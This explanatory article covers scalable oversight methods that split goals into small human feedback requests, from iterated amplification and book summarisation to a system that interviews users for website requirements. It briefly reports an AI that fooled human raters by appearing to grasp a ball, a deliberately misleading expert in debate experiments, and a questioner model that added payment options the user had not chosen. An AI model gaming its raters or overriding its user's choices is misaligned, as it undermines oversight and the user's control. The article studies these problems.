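# Splitting complex goals into simple feedback requests for overseeing AI

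## The problem of directing an AI that knows more than its user

Splitting a complex goal into simple feedback requests is a method for directing an AI system when the person in charge cannot describe the whole goal or check the whole result. An AI model divides the goal into parts and generates a simple question about each one. The person answers by choosing, ranking, saying yes or no, or writing a few words. The model then uses the answers to write instructions for the work or to evaluate existing work. Researchers have tried versions of this on book summaries, website plans, computer programs and long written answers.

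Simple feedback requests are needed because of how people now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models increasingly work as agents, which take a short request, plan a series of steps, use tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and return a finished piece of work. The person who made the request often knows less about that work than the model does. For example, a shop owner can order a website without knowing how a login page stores passwords. Here, a non-expert is someone who has a goal but lacks the knowledge or the time to specify it fully or check the result, so a professional programmer with ten minutes to spare can also be one.

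*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into a "specification gap", in which people leave requirements out of their requests, and a "verification gap", in which they cannot efficiently check the AI's output.

### What people leave out

A user who asks a model to remove the duplicates from a list of numbers may mean one of two things. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Keeping one copy of each number gives 1, 2, 3, 4, while removing every number that occurs more than once gives 1, 3, 4. A human programmer could ask which the user meant. A language model typically assumes the first meaning and writes code that runs without an error, even if the user meant the second.

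That request is ambiguous because a careful reader can find both meanings in the words. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification, where the request is clear but lacks information that the model needs to carry it out. Underspecification is harder to notice because people rarely know what the model lacks, and the model can assume a likely value and answer confidently. In a long exchange, an assumption from an early turn affects every later turn and may become apparent only in the final answer, or never.

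In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a "deep research" agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a report with citations. When a researcher reworded a request after seeing an answer, they compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of 203 cases, the last wording contained information that the first lacked. Of those 176 first requests, 45% lacked a limit on the question, such as a period or a population; 37% lacked the right technical term; and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. The sample is only three people and covers only requests that they reworded, so it cannot show how often first requests fall short. But the 37% suggests that writing longer prompts would not fully solve the problem, because users cannot include a term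 they don't know.

The harm from unclear instructions depends on which part is unclear. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks, removing one part of the instructions at a time or making it vague: the goal, the context, or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do and touch). When the goal was unclear, agents often failed to finish, which a user would notice. When the constraints were unclear, agents finished almost as often as with full instructions (2.1 percentage points less), but their compliance with the intended rules fell by 73 points. A user who looked only at the finished file could not tell that the agent had broken these rules.

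### Why checking afterwards falls short

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About three quarters of those who answered the question on checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other sources online. Comparing sources is a reasonable way to check a date or a dosage, but it works badly for thousands of lines of code. It also cannot show whether the result is what the person wanted, because that information isn't on any website.

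Professionals struggle as well. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company about reviewing code that colleagues now write with AI. Among the 322 who answered the relevant items, 56% said they spend more effort than before verifying that a change addresses the right problem, while 15% disagreed. More of them agreed than disagreed that colleagues now discuss designs with them less in advance. So some of the discussion that used to happen before the work now happens at the end, when the reviewer is already short of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes another company that kept pace by routing work around human reviewers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect that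 the volume of AI output will generally threaten to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports an experiment on handing part of the checking to another AI model. People vetted AI answers faster with explanations from a language model than with only the source documents, but they relied more on the answers and caught fewer of the wrong ones. This matters for any method in which an AI model writes the questions and so determines what the person sees.

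### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems on work they could not do or check unaided. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the 2016 paper that posed the problem was concerned with how to train AI systems with limited human attention. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. These are different problems, but a non-expert commonly faces both.

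Such methods build on a standard technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training adjusts the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. The result can be no more reliable than the ratings. BlueDot Impact, which teaches a course on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI system whose task was to grasp a ball with a simulated hand. It learned to hover the hand in front of the ball, which looked like grasping to the people who rated it.

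In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why this problem gets worse on difficult work. Some tasks have no clear criteria, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. Training an AI for human approval on those tasks leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

One proposed remedy is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Another is to give the human evaluators AI assistants. A third is to split the task into pieces that people can evaluate, an idea older than most of the systems that now use it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank these methods for agents, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

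Most of these proposals are about judging work that already exists. Zhou and colleagues object that this is too late for long tasks, because a model that misreads the request at the start can do a lot of work based on that mistake, which then takes a lot of effort to undo. They prefer to settle what the person wants before the work begins. Some people already do this without special tools. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who set limits for their coding agents in advance and plan the work with them. The developers also watch the agents run and review the code afterwards.

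Feedback requests can be used before or after the work is done. Early experiments with summaries of whole books used small pieces to make finished work easier to judge, while the website study by Zhou and colleagues uses small choices to establish what the work should be. Judging a summary requires knowledge of the book, whereas choosing between two page layouts requires people to know what they want and have some idea of what each layout would be like to use. Agreeing beforehand gives the person something definite to check the result against, but checking is still necessary because a model can build the wrong thing from the right instructions.

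### Divide, ask, record, recombine

Suppose a woman wants to spend a week in Portugal in May with her two children and her mother, who walks with a stick. The quick way to plan the trip is open-ended prompting, which means telling an AI system in free text what she wants. She asks for a week in Portugal for two adults and two children, not too expensive, and the system returns a seven-day itinerary with hotels. The itinerary may be good, but it relies on guesses about what she considers expensive and how well everyone walks. She can read every line and still miss that the hotel in Lisbon is at the top of a long flight of steps, because the itinerary does not mention them. If she continues the conversation, she can correct only the problems she notices.

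The questioner, the AI model that writes the feedback requests and interprets the answers, starts by dividing the goal, here the trip, into a tree. The whole trip is at the top, with parts such as transport, lodging and money beneath it, and some of those divide again. Each part is a node, and a node that does not divide further is a leaf. The questioner makes one small request at each leaf.

| Part of the trip | What her prompt settled | Feedback request | Her answer |
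|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Nothing | Return from Lisbon, or fly into Lisbon and home from Porto? | Home from Porto |
| Lodging | Nothing | Stay only in those two cities, or stop somewhere between them? | Only the two cities |
| Getting about | Nothing | Rank these: train, hire car, coach | Train, car, coach |
| Stairs | Nothing | Can everyone climb a flight of stairs to the room? | No |
| Money | "Not too expensive" | At most €150, €250 or €400 a night for the family? | €250 |

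The questioner records each answer and can use it to change what it asks next. For instance, once the family has decided to fly home from Porto, it no longer needs to ask about spending the whole week in one Lisbon flat. She can also answer that she does not care or does not know. When no leaves remain, the questioner combines the answers into one set of instructions: fly into Lisbon and home from Porto, travel between them by train, book rooms that need no stairs, and spend at most €250 a night. A model writes the itinerary only after this step.

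Travel agents call her choice of flights an open-jaw ticket. She could not have asked for one by name, but she easily picked it when she saw it described, and that is much of the method's appeal. However, she had to answer five questions where one sentence would have produced an itinerary, and a proper tree would have many more leaves. The questioner also decides which options she sees. If she would have liked a week on a farm best of all, there may be no leaf for it, whereas she could have asked for it in free text.

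### Two assumptions

The procedure assumes that the goal can be settled part by part without losing what matters about the whole. Decomposability is the degree to which this is true, and the trip is only partly decomposable. Each day of an itinerary can suit the family while the week as a whole exhausts them. Her price limit and her need for a room without stairs are both sensible, but there may be no room in Lisbon in May that meets both. If the questioner asks about them separately, it will not find out which one she would give up.

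The procedure also assumes that the person can judge each part. The woman knows how well her mother manages stairs, but she can only guess whether fifty minutes is long enough to change planes at an airport she has never seen. Once the questioner has recorded her guess, it looks the same as an informed answer. Saying "I don't know" would be more honest, but it would leave the decision to the model.

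Bowkis and colleagues question both assumptions for a much harder goal, deciding whether a new AI system is safe. They write that existing protocols assume one person can judge every piece clearly and correctly, while in their field experts will still disagree about some pieces. They accept that splitting helps as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but say that how far this is true remains an open question. They also worry about how the judgements are recombined. Ten research papers may each suggest that a system is safe, but if all ten depend on the same unproven theory, counting them as ten separate reasons gives far too much confidence. Answers that depend on one another are also a problem for a holiday or a website, though those goals don't require weighing probabilities in this way.

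The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can break complex tasks into smaller, easier ones. BlueDot Impact reported that, as of early 2024, this did not seem to be true of all tasks. It may still be true of many, so it would be useful to know which ones.

### How researchers test such methods

To test such a method, researchers need to know what result the non-expert should have reached. The sandwich test, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues developed into a full experimental design, gets this knowledge from experts. A non-expert directs a model that is more capable at the task than the non-expert but less reliable than an expert. The non-expert may not use any help from experts, including anything they have already written. The experts then score the result.

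Bowman and colleagues illustrate the design with medical advice. They ask whether people without medical training could get a language model to give only appropriate advice, without consulting clinicians or medical literature. The experts' scores reveal mistakes that the non-experts could not see, so the researchers can revise the method and test it again. They hope to find a method that works the first time, without experts. The design needs a task on which somebody can tell good work from bad, so it can't test the hardest cases for oversight, where nobody can.

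Real participants are slow and expensive, so many experiments replace them with a simulated user, a language model that is given a hidden goal and told to answer as a person with that goal would. This makes it practical to run the same test many times. However, the simulated user starts with a complete, written goal, which real users usually lack.

A model judge similarly replaces the expert with a language model that scores a result, usually against a list of criteria. Wen and colleagues used one to grade research reports that would have taken people a long time to read. Some experiments use language models for the questioner, the user and the judge. All three may then have the same defaults for what an ordinary website or a good report contains, so the method can score better than it would with a person whose wishes are even slightly unusual.

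## Early experiments with splitting tasks for human feedback

Researchers hoped that splitting tasks would let people supervise very hard work without any one of them understanding all of it. *Factored Cognition*, by the research nonprofit Ought, illustrates this with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a hard question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy can delegate to 100 more, the group has an enormous amount of thinking time, although nobody in it works for more than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know what such a group could and couldn't do. Two papers from 2018 proposed ways to train AI systems using the same principle.

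### Iterated amplification

Some tasks are too large for a person to perform or judge alone, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Training an AI system on such a task requires a signal that indicates which answers are better, and nobody can provide one directly. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed building this signal from answers to easier questions. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of the model in training answer them, and the person combines those answers to answer the original question. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. This makes it better at answering subquestions, so the person can use it on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

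In one of the five test problems, a table lists which item comes next for each of 64 items, and the question is where item 5 leads after 12 steps. Taking 12 steps is the same as taking 6 steps twice, so the first subquestion is where item 5 leads after 6 steps, and the second is where 6 more steps lead from there. Each set of 6 steps can be split into two sets of 3, which anyone can follow by looking them up in the table. At the start of training, the model answers at random, so only questions of two or three steps get reliable answers. Once the model has learned those, it can help with questions of four to seven steps, and then with longer ones.

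Iterated amplification solved all five problems almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question and combine the answers, compared with tens of millions of examples for ordinary training. It needed so few because a second model learned to imitate the splitting.

An algorithm written for each problem did the splitting, however, and no people took part. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks. They argue that people probably can, because organisations often outperform individuals and the split only has to help a little for the model to keep improving. For the transit system, they suggest comparing the designs' usefulness, costs and risks separately, then dividing each of those again. Someone must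 still decide how much extra cost a more reliable service is worth. The method has no separate statement of the goal, so the model has to learn such values from how the person splits questions and weighs the answers.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applied task splitting to evaluation. A reward model is the part of reinforcement learning from human feedback that predicts people's ratings. In recursive reward modelling, the user trains assistants on simpler tasks, and these assistants then help the user rate the next, more capable system.

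In one proposal, AI assistants help a user evaluate an AI system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so one assistant summarises the plot, another follows how the characters develop, and others check the grammar and the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistants in the same way as the system that writes the novels. The proposal depends on the assumption that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it.

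It also depends on a complete list of things to evaluate. If no assistant checks whether the ending makes sense, training won't reward the new system for writing endings that do. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI system propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for omissions. They leave open whether small mistakes by the assistants would grow into larger ones in the systems they help train.

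### Ought's experiments with people

Ought began testing with volunteers whether people could work this way. Ought (2018) describes seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI and similar organisations. In most sessions, the group worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each participant saw one small part of the problem, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or split it further. Questions that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so most were unfinished when the session ended. Ought still thought that the participants could learn to solve them reliably with more time and practice.

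In a parallel experiment called Relay, each programmer had ten minutes to work on a mathematical puzzle before passing notes and code to the next person. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. This is weak evidence against splitting, because some of the participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either, and each puzzle received only about seven attempts on average.

By 2019 Ought had switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that producing answers to any interesting question required extremely large trees of subquestions. In the new design, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read the review offered different answers, one honest and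 one deliberately misleading. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts again gave competing answers to each, and another judge had to choose between them in the same way. Nobody could lie about quotations from the review.

Ought could not show that judges reliably picked the honest answer. The trees were also still too large. In one, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without producing a final answer.

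The next experiment used much smaller trees. For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built the best case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert chose quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each rated one step of the argument, such as whether the quotations supported a subclaim. Ought accepted the claim only if every step passed.

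There were 49 of these trees. By their combined ratings, the judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones, so they were right 69% of the time. Judges who saw only the claim performed at chance. But the 69% depends on a pass mark that Ought chose after seeing the data, and two other settings it tried gave 59% and 55%. Simpler trees, with quotations but no subclaims, reached 65%, which is too close to 69% to show that the extra level of splitting helped.

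The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", but the critic was insulting immature adults. This was clear from the rest of the review and not from any short quotation, so the second expert could not rebut the claim. In another review, a paragraph was plainly favourable although none of its sentences praised the film. Judges also had trouble noticing when key evidence was missing. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one of the settings and found that judges had made this mistake in eight of them.

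### Summarising a book in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried splitting on a much larger scale, with the real task of summarizing books and paid human labelers. They used GPT-3, a language model that could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. That is about 1,500 words, while the books they trained it on averaged more than 100,000.

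A simple program cut each book into passages, preferably at chapter boundaries or blank lines. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book.

| Level of the tree | Input | Longest summary allowed | Summaries per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| Next level | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens | About 20 |
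| Upper levels | Usually 2 to 8 summaries from the level below | 384 tokens | A few, then one for the whole book |

A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also received as many summaries of the earlier text as would fit.

The labelers worked on one node at a time. At first they wrote summaries, which the model learned to imitate. Later they chose the better of two summaries by the model, and these choices were the human feedback for reinforcement learning. Their instructions were to check that a summary covered the important points, was accurate and made sense on its own. Higher up the tree, they also looked for larger themes instead of a list of events.

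A labeler needed about two and a half minutes to read a passage, four to write a summary and one and a half to compare two summaries. Because labelers usually made three comparisons for each passage they read, Wu and colleagues could collect comparisons more than three times as fast as written summaries. After the first 5,000 to 10,000 written summaries, comparisons also improved the model more for the same amount of human time. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average, and summarising it took another hour.

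The researchers tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15% got a 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got these scores too, but they were significantly better on average. The model's summaries often read like a list of events.

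The method allowed training that had been impractical, since few projects could pay people to read thousands of books. But the labelers' judgements of small pieces were not as valuable as a judgement of the whole. The whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at individual nodes, and training on every level of the tree worked no better than training on only the first group of leaves and the node above them. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain this and did not rule out a bug. Labelers agreed with each other less when they had to work from confusing summaries, which probably contributed.

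### How context was lost

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model received only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage.

The procedure made this kind of mistake difficult to correct. Wu and colleagues told labelers to compare each summary only with the text the model had received, which above the leaves consisted of other summaries. A labeler one level up who read about a marriage proposal would therefore have judged a summary accurate if it repeated this. The training also treated each node separately, so a low score for the whole-book summary did not penalise the leaf where the error began.

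The researchers considered letting labelers consult the original book at every level, but decided against it because the model could take only short inputs and labelers would have had more work. The tree still made errors traceable, since anyone who doubted a proposed summary could follow it down through the lower-level summaries to the original passage.

Other losses could not be traced to a mistake in any one summary. A detail in a detective story may seem trivial until the last chapter, and by then the summaries have dropped it. A growing resentment between two characters may appear in fifty small remarks, none important enough to include in a summary of its own passage. The final summary can therefore miss what the book is about even when every leaf summary is correct. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he became president.

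Non-fiction books also tended to get higher ratings. Six of the 40 test books were non-fiction, and five of those were among the seven with the highest average ratings. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the labelers' reports that the model confused characters and mishandled flashbacks. A chapter of a history book probably depends less on the other chapters than a chapter of a novel does, so it loses less when read alone.

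### What splitting offers now that models can read whole books

Researchers cut up books partly because GPT-3 could take in only a short text at a time. That limit has largely disappeared. Current models can take in a whole novel, although they don't always use it well. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that two commercial models wrote from the full text of famous books with summaries they wrote from memory. The summaries from the full text were usually better, but for some books, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, the summaries from memory often won. Language models judged the summaries, so human readers still need to confirm the results.

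Splitting can still help the model itself. The system in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) keeps a long text outside the model's input, and the model writes code to search the text and call itself on selected parts. This often beat reading the text directly by more than ten percentage points, at a similar cost. But *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) found that the same approach often did worse than direct reading on texts under about 131,000 tokens, roughly the length of a 100,000-word novel. Splitting may therefore now make the model's work worse for many ordinary books.

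Keeping parts separate can also help a model on unfamiliar problems, even when length isn't an issue. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) argues that a model which sees all the earlier steps of a problem can learn shortcuts that work only on its training examples. Hiding irrelevant steps removes those shortcuts. But it is hard to know what is irrelevant. In the *Pride and Prejudice* example, the model needed the rest of the chapter.

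The overseer's position has changed much less, because people still read at the same speed. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) cites a cost of $200 to $250 per book for people to check summaries, which covered ten hours of work, not including reading the book. It also tests a partial remedy for lost context, which is to give the model relevant passages from the original when it combines summaries. This generally made the final summaries more faithful to the source. A human checker could use the same passages.

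However, if a model reads the whole book at once, there is no tree of intermediate summaries to inspect. In the 2021 system, the tree recorded how the final summary was produced. An overseer can ask a newer model to list supporting passages afterwards, but the model may not have based its summary on them, particularly if the book was in its training data. Ought later committed to supervising how an AI system reaches an answer instead of only the outcome, and built Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers.

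Splitting can also divide the checking among people with different expertise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers questions that no single expert can fully answer, but where each expert can rule out an answer within their own field. With enough of these partial judgements, researchers can estimate how often an AI system is right without knowing every correct answer. This method works better for questions with a fixed set of possible answers than for book summaries.

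Help with judging does not always improve people's judgements. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged answers with different kinds of assistance, on subjects where they probably knew nothing the AI model didn't. The assistance gave no overall advantage. In the second study, experts considered much of the AI-written guidance unhelpful, so better guidance might have changed the result. Neither study tested splitting a question into a tree of smaller ones.

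The open problems listed in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still include which tasks people can usefully split and how to split them without losing the purpose of the oversight. Wu and colleagues ended with much the same question five years earlier.

### From dividing the work to dividing what the user wants

In the book experiment, the researchers set the criteria for a good summary in advance, and the labelers applied them to small pieces of work. A reader could not ask for a summary that covered only the love story or did not give away the ending. Ought's judges likewise had to find out what a critic thought, regardless of their own preferences.

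Later systems, such as the one in Zhou and colleagues' website study, use trees to find out what the user wants. A labeler who doubted a summary could check it against the original passage, but no such text exists for a user's preferences, so only the user can notice if the tree leaves out something that matters to them.

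## How a website request becomes a tree of choices

Zhou and colleagues built a system that turns a short request for a website into a requirements document, which is written before software is built and describes what it should do. Along the way, the user answers a series of small questions, mostly by choosing or ranking. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the work in its 2026 programme under a new title, *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight*.

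The researchers end the process with a document because it is much easier to assess than a finished website. Reviewing a lot of code takes expertise, and a reviewer can easily mistake a programming error for a misunderstood request. A coding agent can then build the site from the document. Every document has the same five parts: a product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and reliability), user experience design, and business rules (such as which articles only subscribers can read).

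### The procedure

The system works in six steps, four of which repeat:

1. A model reads the request and divides the planned document into a tree.
2. A program finds the next unfinished leaf. It searches depth first, which means that it finishes one branch before starting another.
3. The questioner discusses that leaf, and nothing else, with the person.
4. The questioner condenses the answers into a short summary, which the paper calls a node preference, and adds it to a record of everything decided so far.
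5. A model compares the rest of the tree with this record and adds, removes or changes nodes where necessary. The program then goes back to step 2, unless no unfinished leaves remain.
6. A model writes the requirements document from the tree and the record.

The published pseudocode omits step 5, which appears only in the accompanying text and prompts. Anyone who copied the pseudocode alone would get an interview whose list of topics never changes. Step 3 also has a gap. The pseudocode passes the record of earlier decisions to the questioner, but the questioner's published prompt, which has a place for the original request, has no place for that record. Someone rebuilding the system would have to add one.

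Language models follow written prompts to do everything except the search for the next leaf. In the main tests, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled all the roles on the system's side. When Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the questions, a smaller model called o4-mini revised the tree, because Gemini did not reliably produce the required JSON, a standard format for nested data that programs can read. Each node has a description and a mark showing whether it is finished, and each leaf also lists features to discuss. A parent node presumably counts as finished once all its leaves do.

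A tree with 20 leaves therefore takes 20 short conversations and 20 checks of the remaining plan, plus one step at the start and one at the end. An answer can change only the questions that come after it, so the order of the branches can affect the result. In the trees printed in the paper, the product overview comes first, and the person decides what the site is for before discussing how it works.

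### The first tree for a news site

The paper's worked example is a Spanish-language news website. To build the tree, Zhou and colleagues instruct the model to act as a senior product director who is planning an interview with a client. They warn it that the request may be highly ambiguous and tell it to use its knowledge of the industry to "expand and refine" what the person wants. For the news site, the first two parts of the tree were:

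- Product overview
  - Product positioning: target audience, difference from competitors, brand value, core competitive advantages
  - Market analysis: market size, reading habits, competitors, opportunities
  - Business model: advertising, subscriptions, content licensing, other income
- Core functional modules
  - Content management system
    - Content creation: article editor, multimedia upload, draft saving, collaborative editing and three other features
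    - Content review: several levels of review, fact-checking tools, detection of sensitive words, legal checks
    - Content publishing: scheduled publishing, several platforms, version control, categories

Someone who wants a news site might never think of legal checks or of keeping earlier versions of an article. By listing these in advance, the model supplies knowledge the person lacks, as in the earlier, smaller example of the open-jaw ticket. But the model produces the tree before the person has answered any questions, and the tree describes an ordinary news site, so it may have no leaf for an unusual wish.

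### Two questions about positioning

Product positioning was the first unfinished leaf. The questioner asked which readers the site should put first and described three groups:

- A: professionals who follow current affairs, such as officials, lawyers and academics, and who need rigorous analysis
- B: younger people who care about public issues and get their news through social media
- C: general readers who are tired of clickbait and want to understand major events quickly

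The user could pick one group or rank them. The answer was A, then C, then B, with a confidence of 0.8.

The next question, which built on that answer, was where the site should invest most to appeal to professionals and gain a competitive advantage. The options were data-driven journalism (A), investigative reporting (B), analysis by outside experts (C), and comparisons between Latin American countries (D). The user chose A alone, with a confidence of 0.9.

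Each option came with a sentence or two of explanation, so a non-expert could answer without already knowing what "data-driven journalism" meant. Such explanations can also lead the user. In the question about readers, professionals were described as needing "data-driven analysis", so a user who put them first had already been nudged toward an answer to the next question.

### What the questioner does with each answer

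Choosing and ranking are the normal forms of answer. The user can also reply DontKnow or DontCare, and gives a confidence between 0 (very uncertain) and 1 (very certain) with each decision. Zhou and colleagues tell the questioner how to respond:

| Answer | How the questioner should interpret it | What it should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Choice or ranking | The user has a preference | Use it in the rest of the discussion and in the summary |
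| DontKnow | The question is probably too technical | Explain further |
| DontCare | The topic is outside the user's concerns, or the question missed what the user cares about | Skip it or ask from another angle |
| Any answer with low confidence | The user is unsure | Give stronger guidance and more explanation |

The difference between DontKnow and DontCare matters because a questioner that mistakes the first for the second would move on too soon. A shop owner who can't say how a site should store passwords probably still wants them to be safe. In one of the paper's examples, the questioner asked whether a site should check all user reviews, monitor them after publication, or treat different kinds differently. The user didn't know and perhaps didn't care. The questioner then asked what mattered most for the security of the content, a relaxed and open site or stricter measures. Anyone can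 answer that question because it is about values, not procedures. But the model still has to turn the answer into a procedure, which the user may be no better able to judge than before.

The rule for low confidence is harder to defend. More explanation should help, but "stronger guidance" means the model pushes hardest when the user has the least basis for resisting. The prompt also does not define low confidence, and the confidence score does not always measure the same thing. Zhou and colleagues tell their simulated users that it typically depends on how well the hidden document covers the question. A real person with no such document might report 0.9 about something they have never considered carefully.

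Real people also answered by accepting the model's recommendations. In a session about a tool for monitoring website speed, the questioner offered to simplify its questions and told the participant to reply "use recommended" if unsure. It then asked three questions, including what should count as a slow page, with options such as the time until the main content is visible and the time until the server first responds. The participant accepted the recommendation on two and gave a preference only on which parts of the world to cover. This is a quick way through a long interview, and it may be the right one for someone with no view on server response times. But the record then contains two decisions that the model made and the user formally approved.

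The prompt includes some protection against badly chosen options, in that the questioner should check from time to time whether its directions cover what the user cares about. In a session about a university website, the questioner added "Other" to a list of five possible objectives. Neither of the two printed questions about the news site had that option.

### From answers to a summary

When the questioner has learned enough about a leaf, it writes a specification for it and closes the discussion. The specification must include an overview and the core features. It covers technical points, the elements of the page and how they respond to users only if the discussion did. For the news site, the summary of product positioning contained:

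- a primary audience of professionals and a secondary audience of general readers
- data-driven journalism as the site's core focus
- a slogan promising verifiable truth, with data behind every story
- a commitment to transparent sources
- advice to hire journalists who understand data and analysts who understand journalism

The paper shows only two questions but mentions several rounds of interaction, so the slogan and the staffing advice may have come from other answers or from the model. Zhou and colleagues tell the questioner not to add points beyond the discussion, but also to base the summary on the conversation "and your decisions".

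The summary omits some of what the user expressed. It doesn't mention younger readers, whom the user ranked third. The user may have wanted to exclude them or may have just liked the other groups better, and the ranking doesn't show which. The summary also omits both confidence figures. If only the summary goes into the record, later steps will have no record that the user was less sure about the audience than about the journalism.

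The paper also prints a requirements document for *La República*, a Peruvian newspaper, which appears to be the hidden goal behind this example. Its core functions include data journalism and a fact-checking service, and one stated purpose of the fact-checking service is "Building Core Competitive Advantages for the Platform". The question about competitive advantage offered four options, none of which was fact-checking. The user chose sensibly among them and reported high confidence, and the summary then made data journalism the focus of the whole site. Fact-checking tools remained in the tree under content review, so the final document could still include them, but as part of the editors' workflow rather than as a competitive advantage.

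### Revising the tree

After each summary, a model receives the original request, the latest decisions, the current tree and a list of the unfinished nodes. It can add or remove a node, change a node's description or structure, or leave the tree unchanged. Zhou and colleagues set four limits on these changes. The five main headings stay the same unless the user explicitly asks for a change, and finished nodes stay as they are. The plan must remain logical, and it should stay about as complex as before.

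In the news example, the model marked product positioning as finished and deleted the market-analysis branch, leaving business model as the next topic. A comment in the printed tree attributes the deletion to the user's preference, but neither printed question was about market analysis. An unprinted question may have covered it, or the model may have decided that a user who had already chosen an audience no longer needed to discuss market size. That would be reasonable, since a website description doesn't need it.

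However, the procedure has no step where the user can see the revised tree or object to a deletion. The user can notice a badly worded question on the screen, but nothing there shows that a branch is missing. A list of removed topics, with an option to restore them, would take the user a few seconds to check.

A site offering online tools gives a clearer example of a useful revision. The questioner asked whether visitors (the paper calls them "tourists") should be able to use the existing tools, upload one or two of their own, or do everything, with a mark on whatever they contribute. The user chose the last option. The model then replaced the node on managing visitors with one on managing visitors' marks, and the final document described watermarks on their uploads. With a fixed questionnaire, the user would probably have gone on to answer questions about restrictions they had just rejected.

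### Decisions the model keeps

The user makes only some of the decisions. Zhou and colleagues tell the questioner to form its own plan for each leaf first and then ask about the essential choices. It does not need to ask about requirements that are already clear or cases where it knows the best option. This keeps the interview to a tolerable length, but it relies on the questioner to judge its own competence. If the questioner is confident in the wrong option, it won't ask the user.

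The questioner's plan must also be "sufficiently advanced" as well as faithful to what the user wants, and these aims can conflict. In another example, the questioner asked a user to choose between Alipay, Apple Pay and credit cards. The user chose Alipay, but the final document listed all three, along with WeChat Pay and payment on delivery in some areas. Zhou and colleagues present this as a balance between the user's preference and expert practice, and many shops do want several ways to pay. But the questioner didn't ask why the user chose only Alipay, and a shop owner might choose one method to keep fees or bookkeeping simple.

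The model that writes the final document is allowed to reorganise the material but not to add features. It is unclear whether it broke this rule or the questioner had already put the extra methods in its summary, but the effect on the user is the same.

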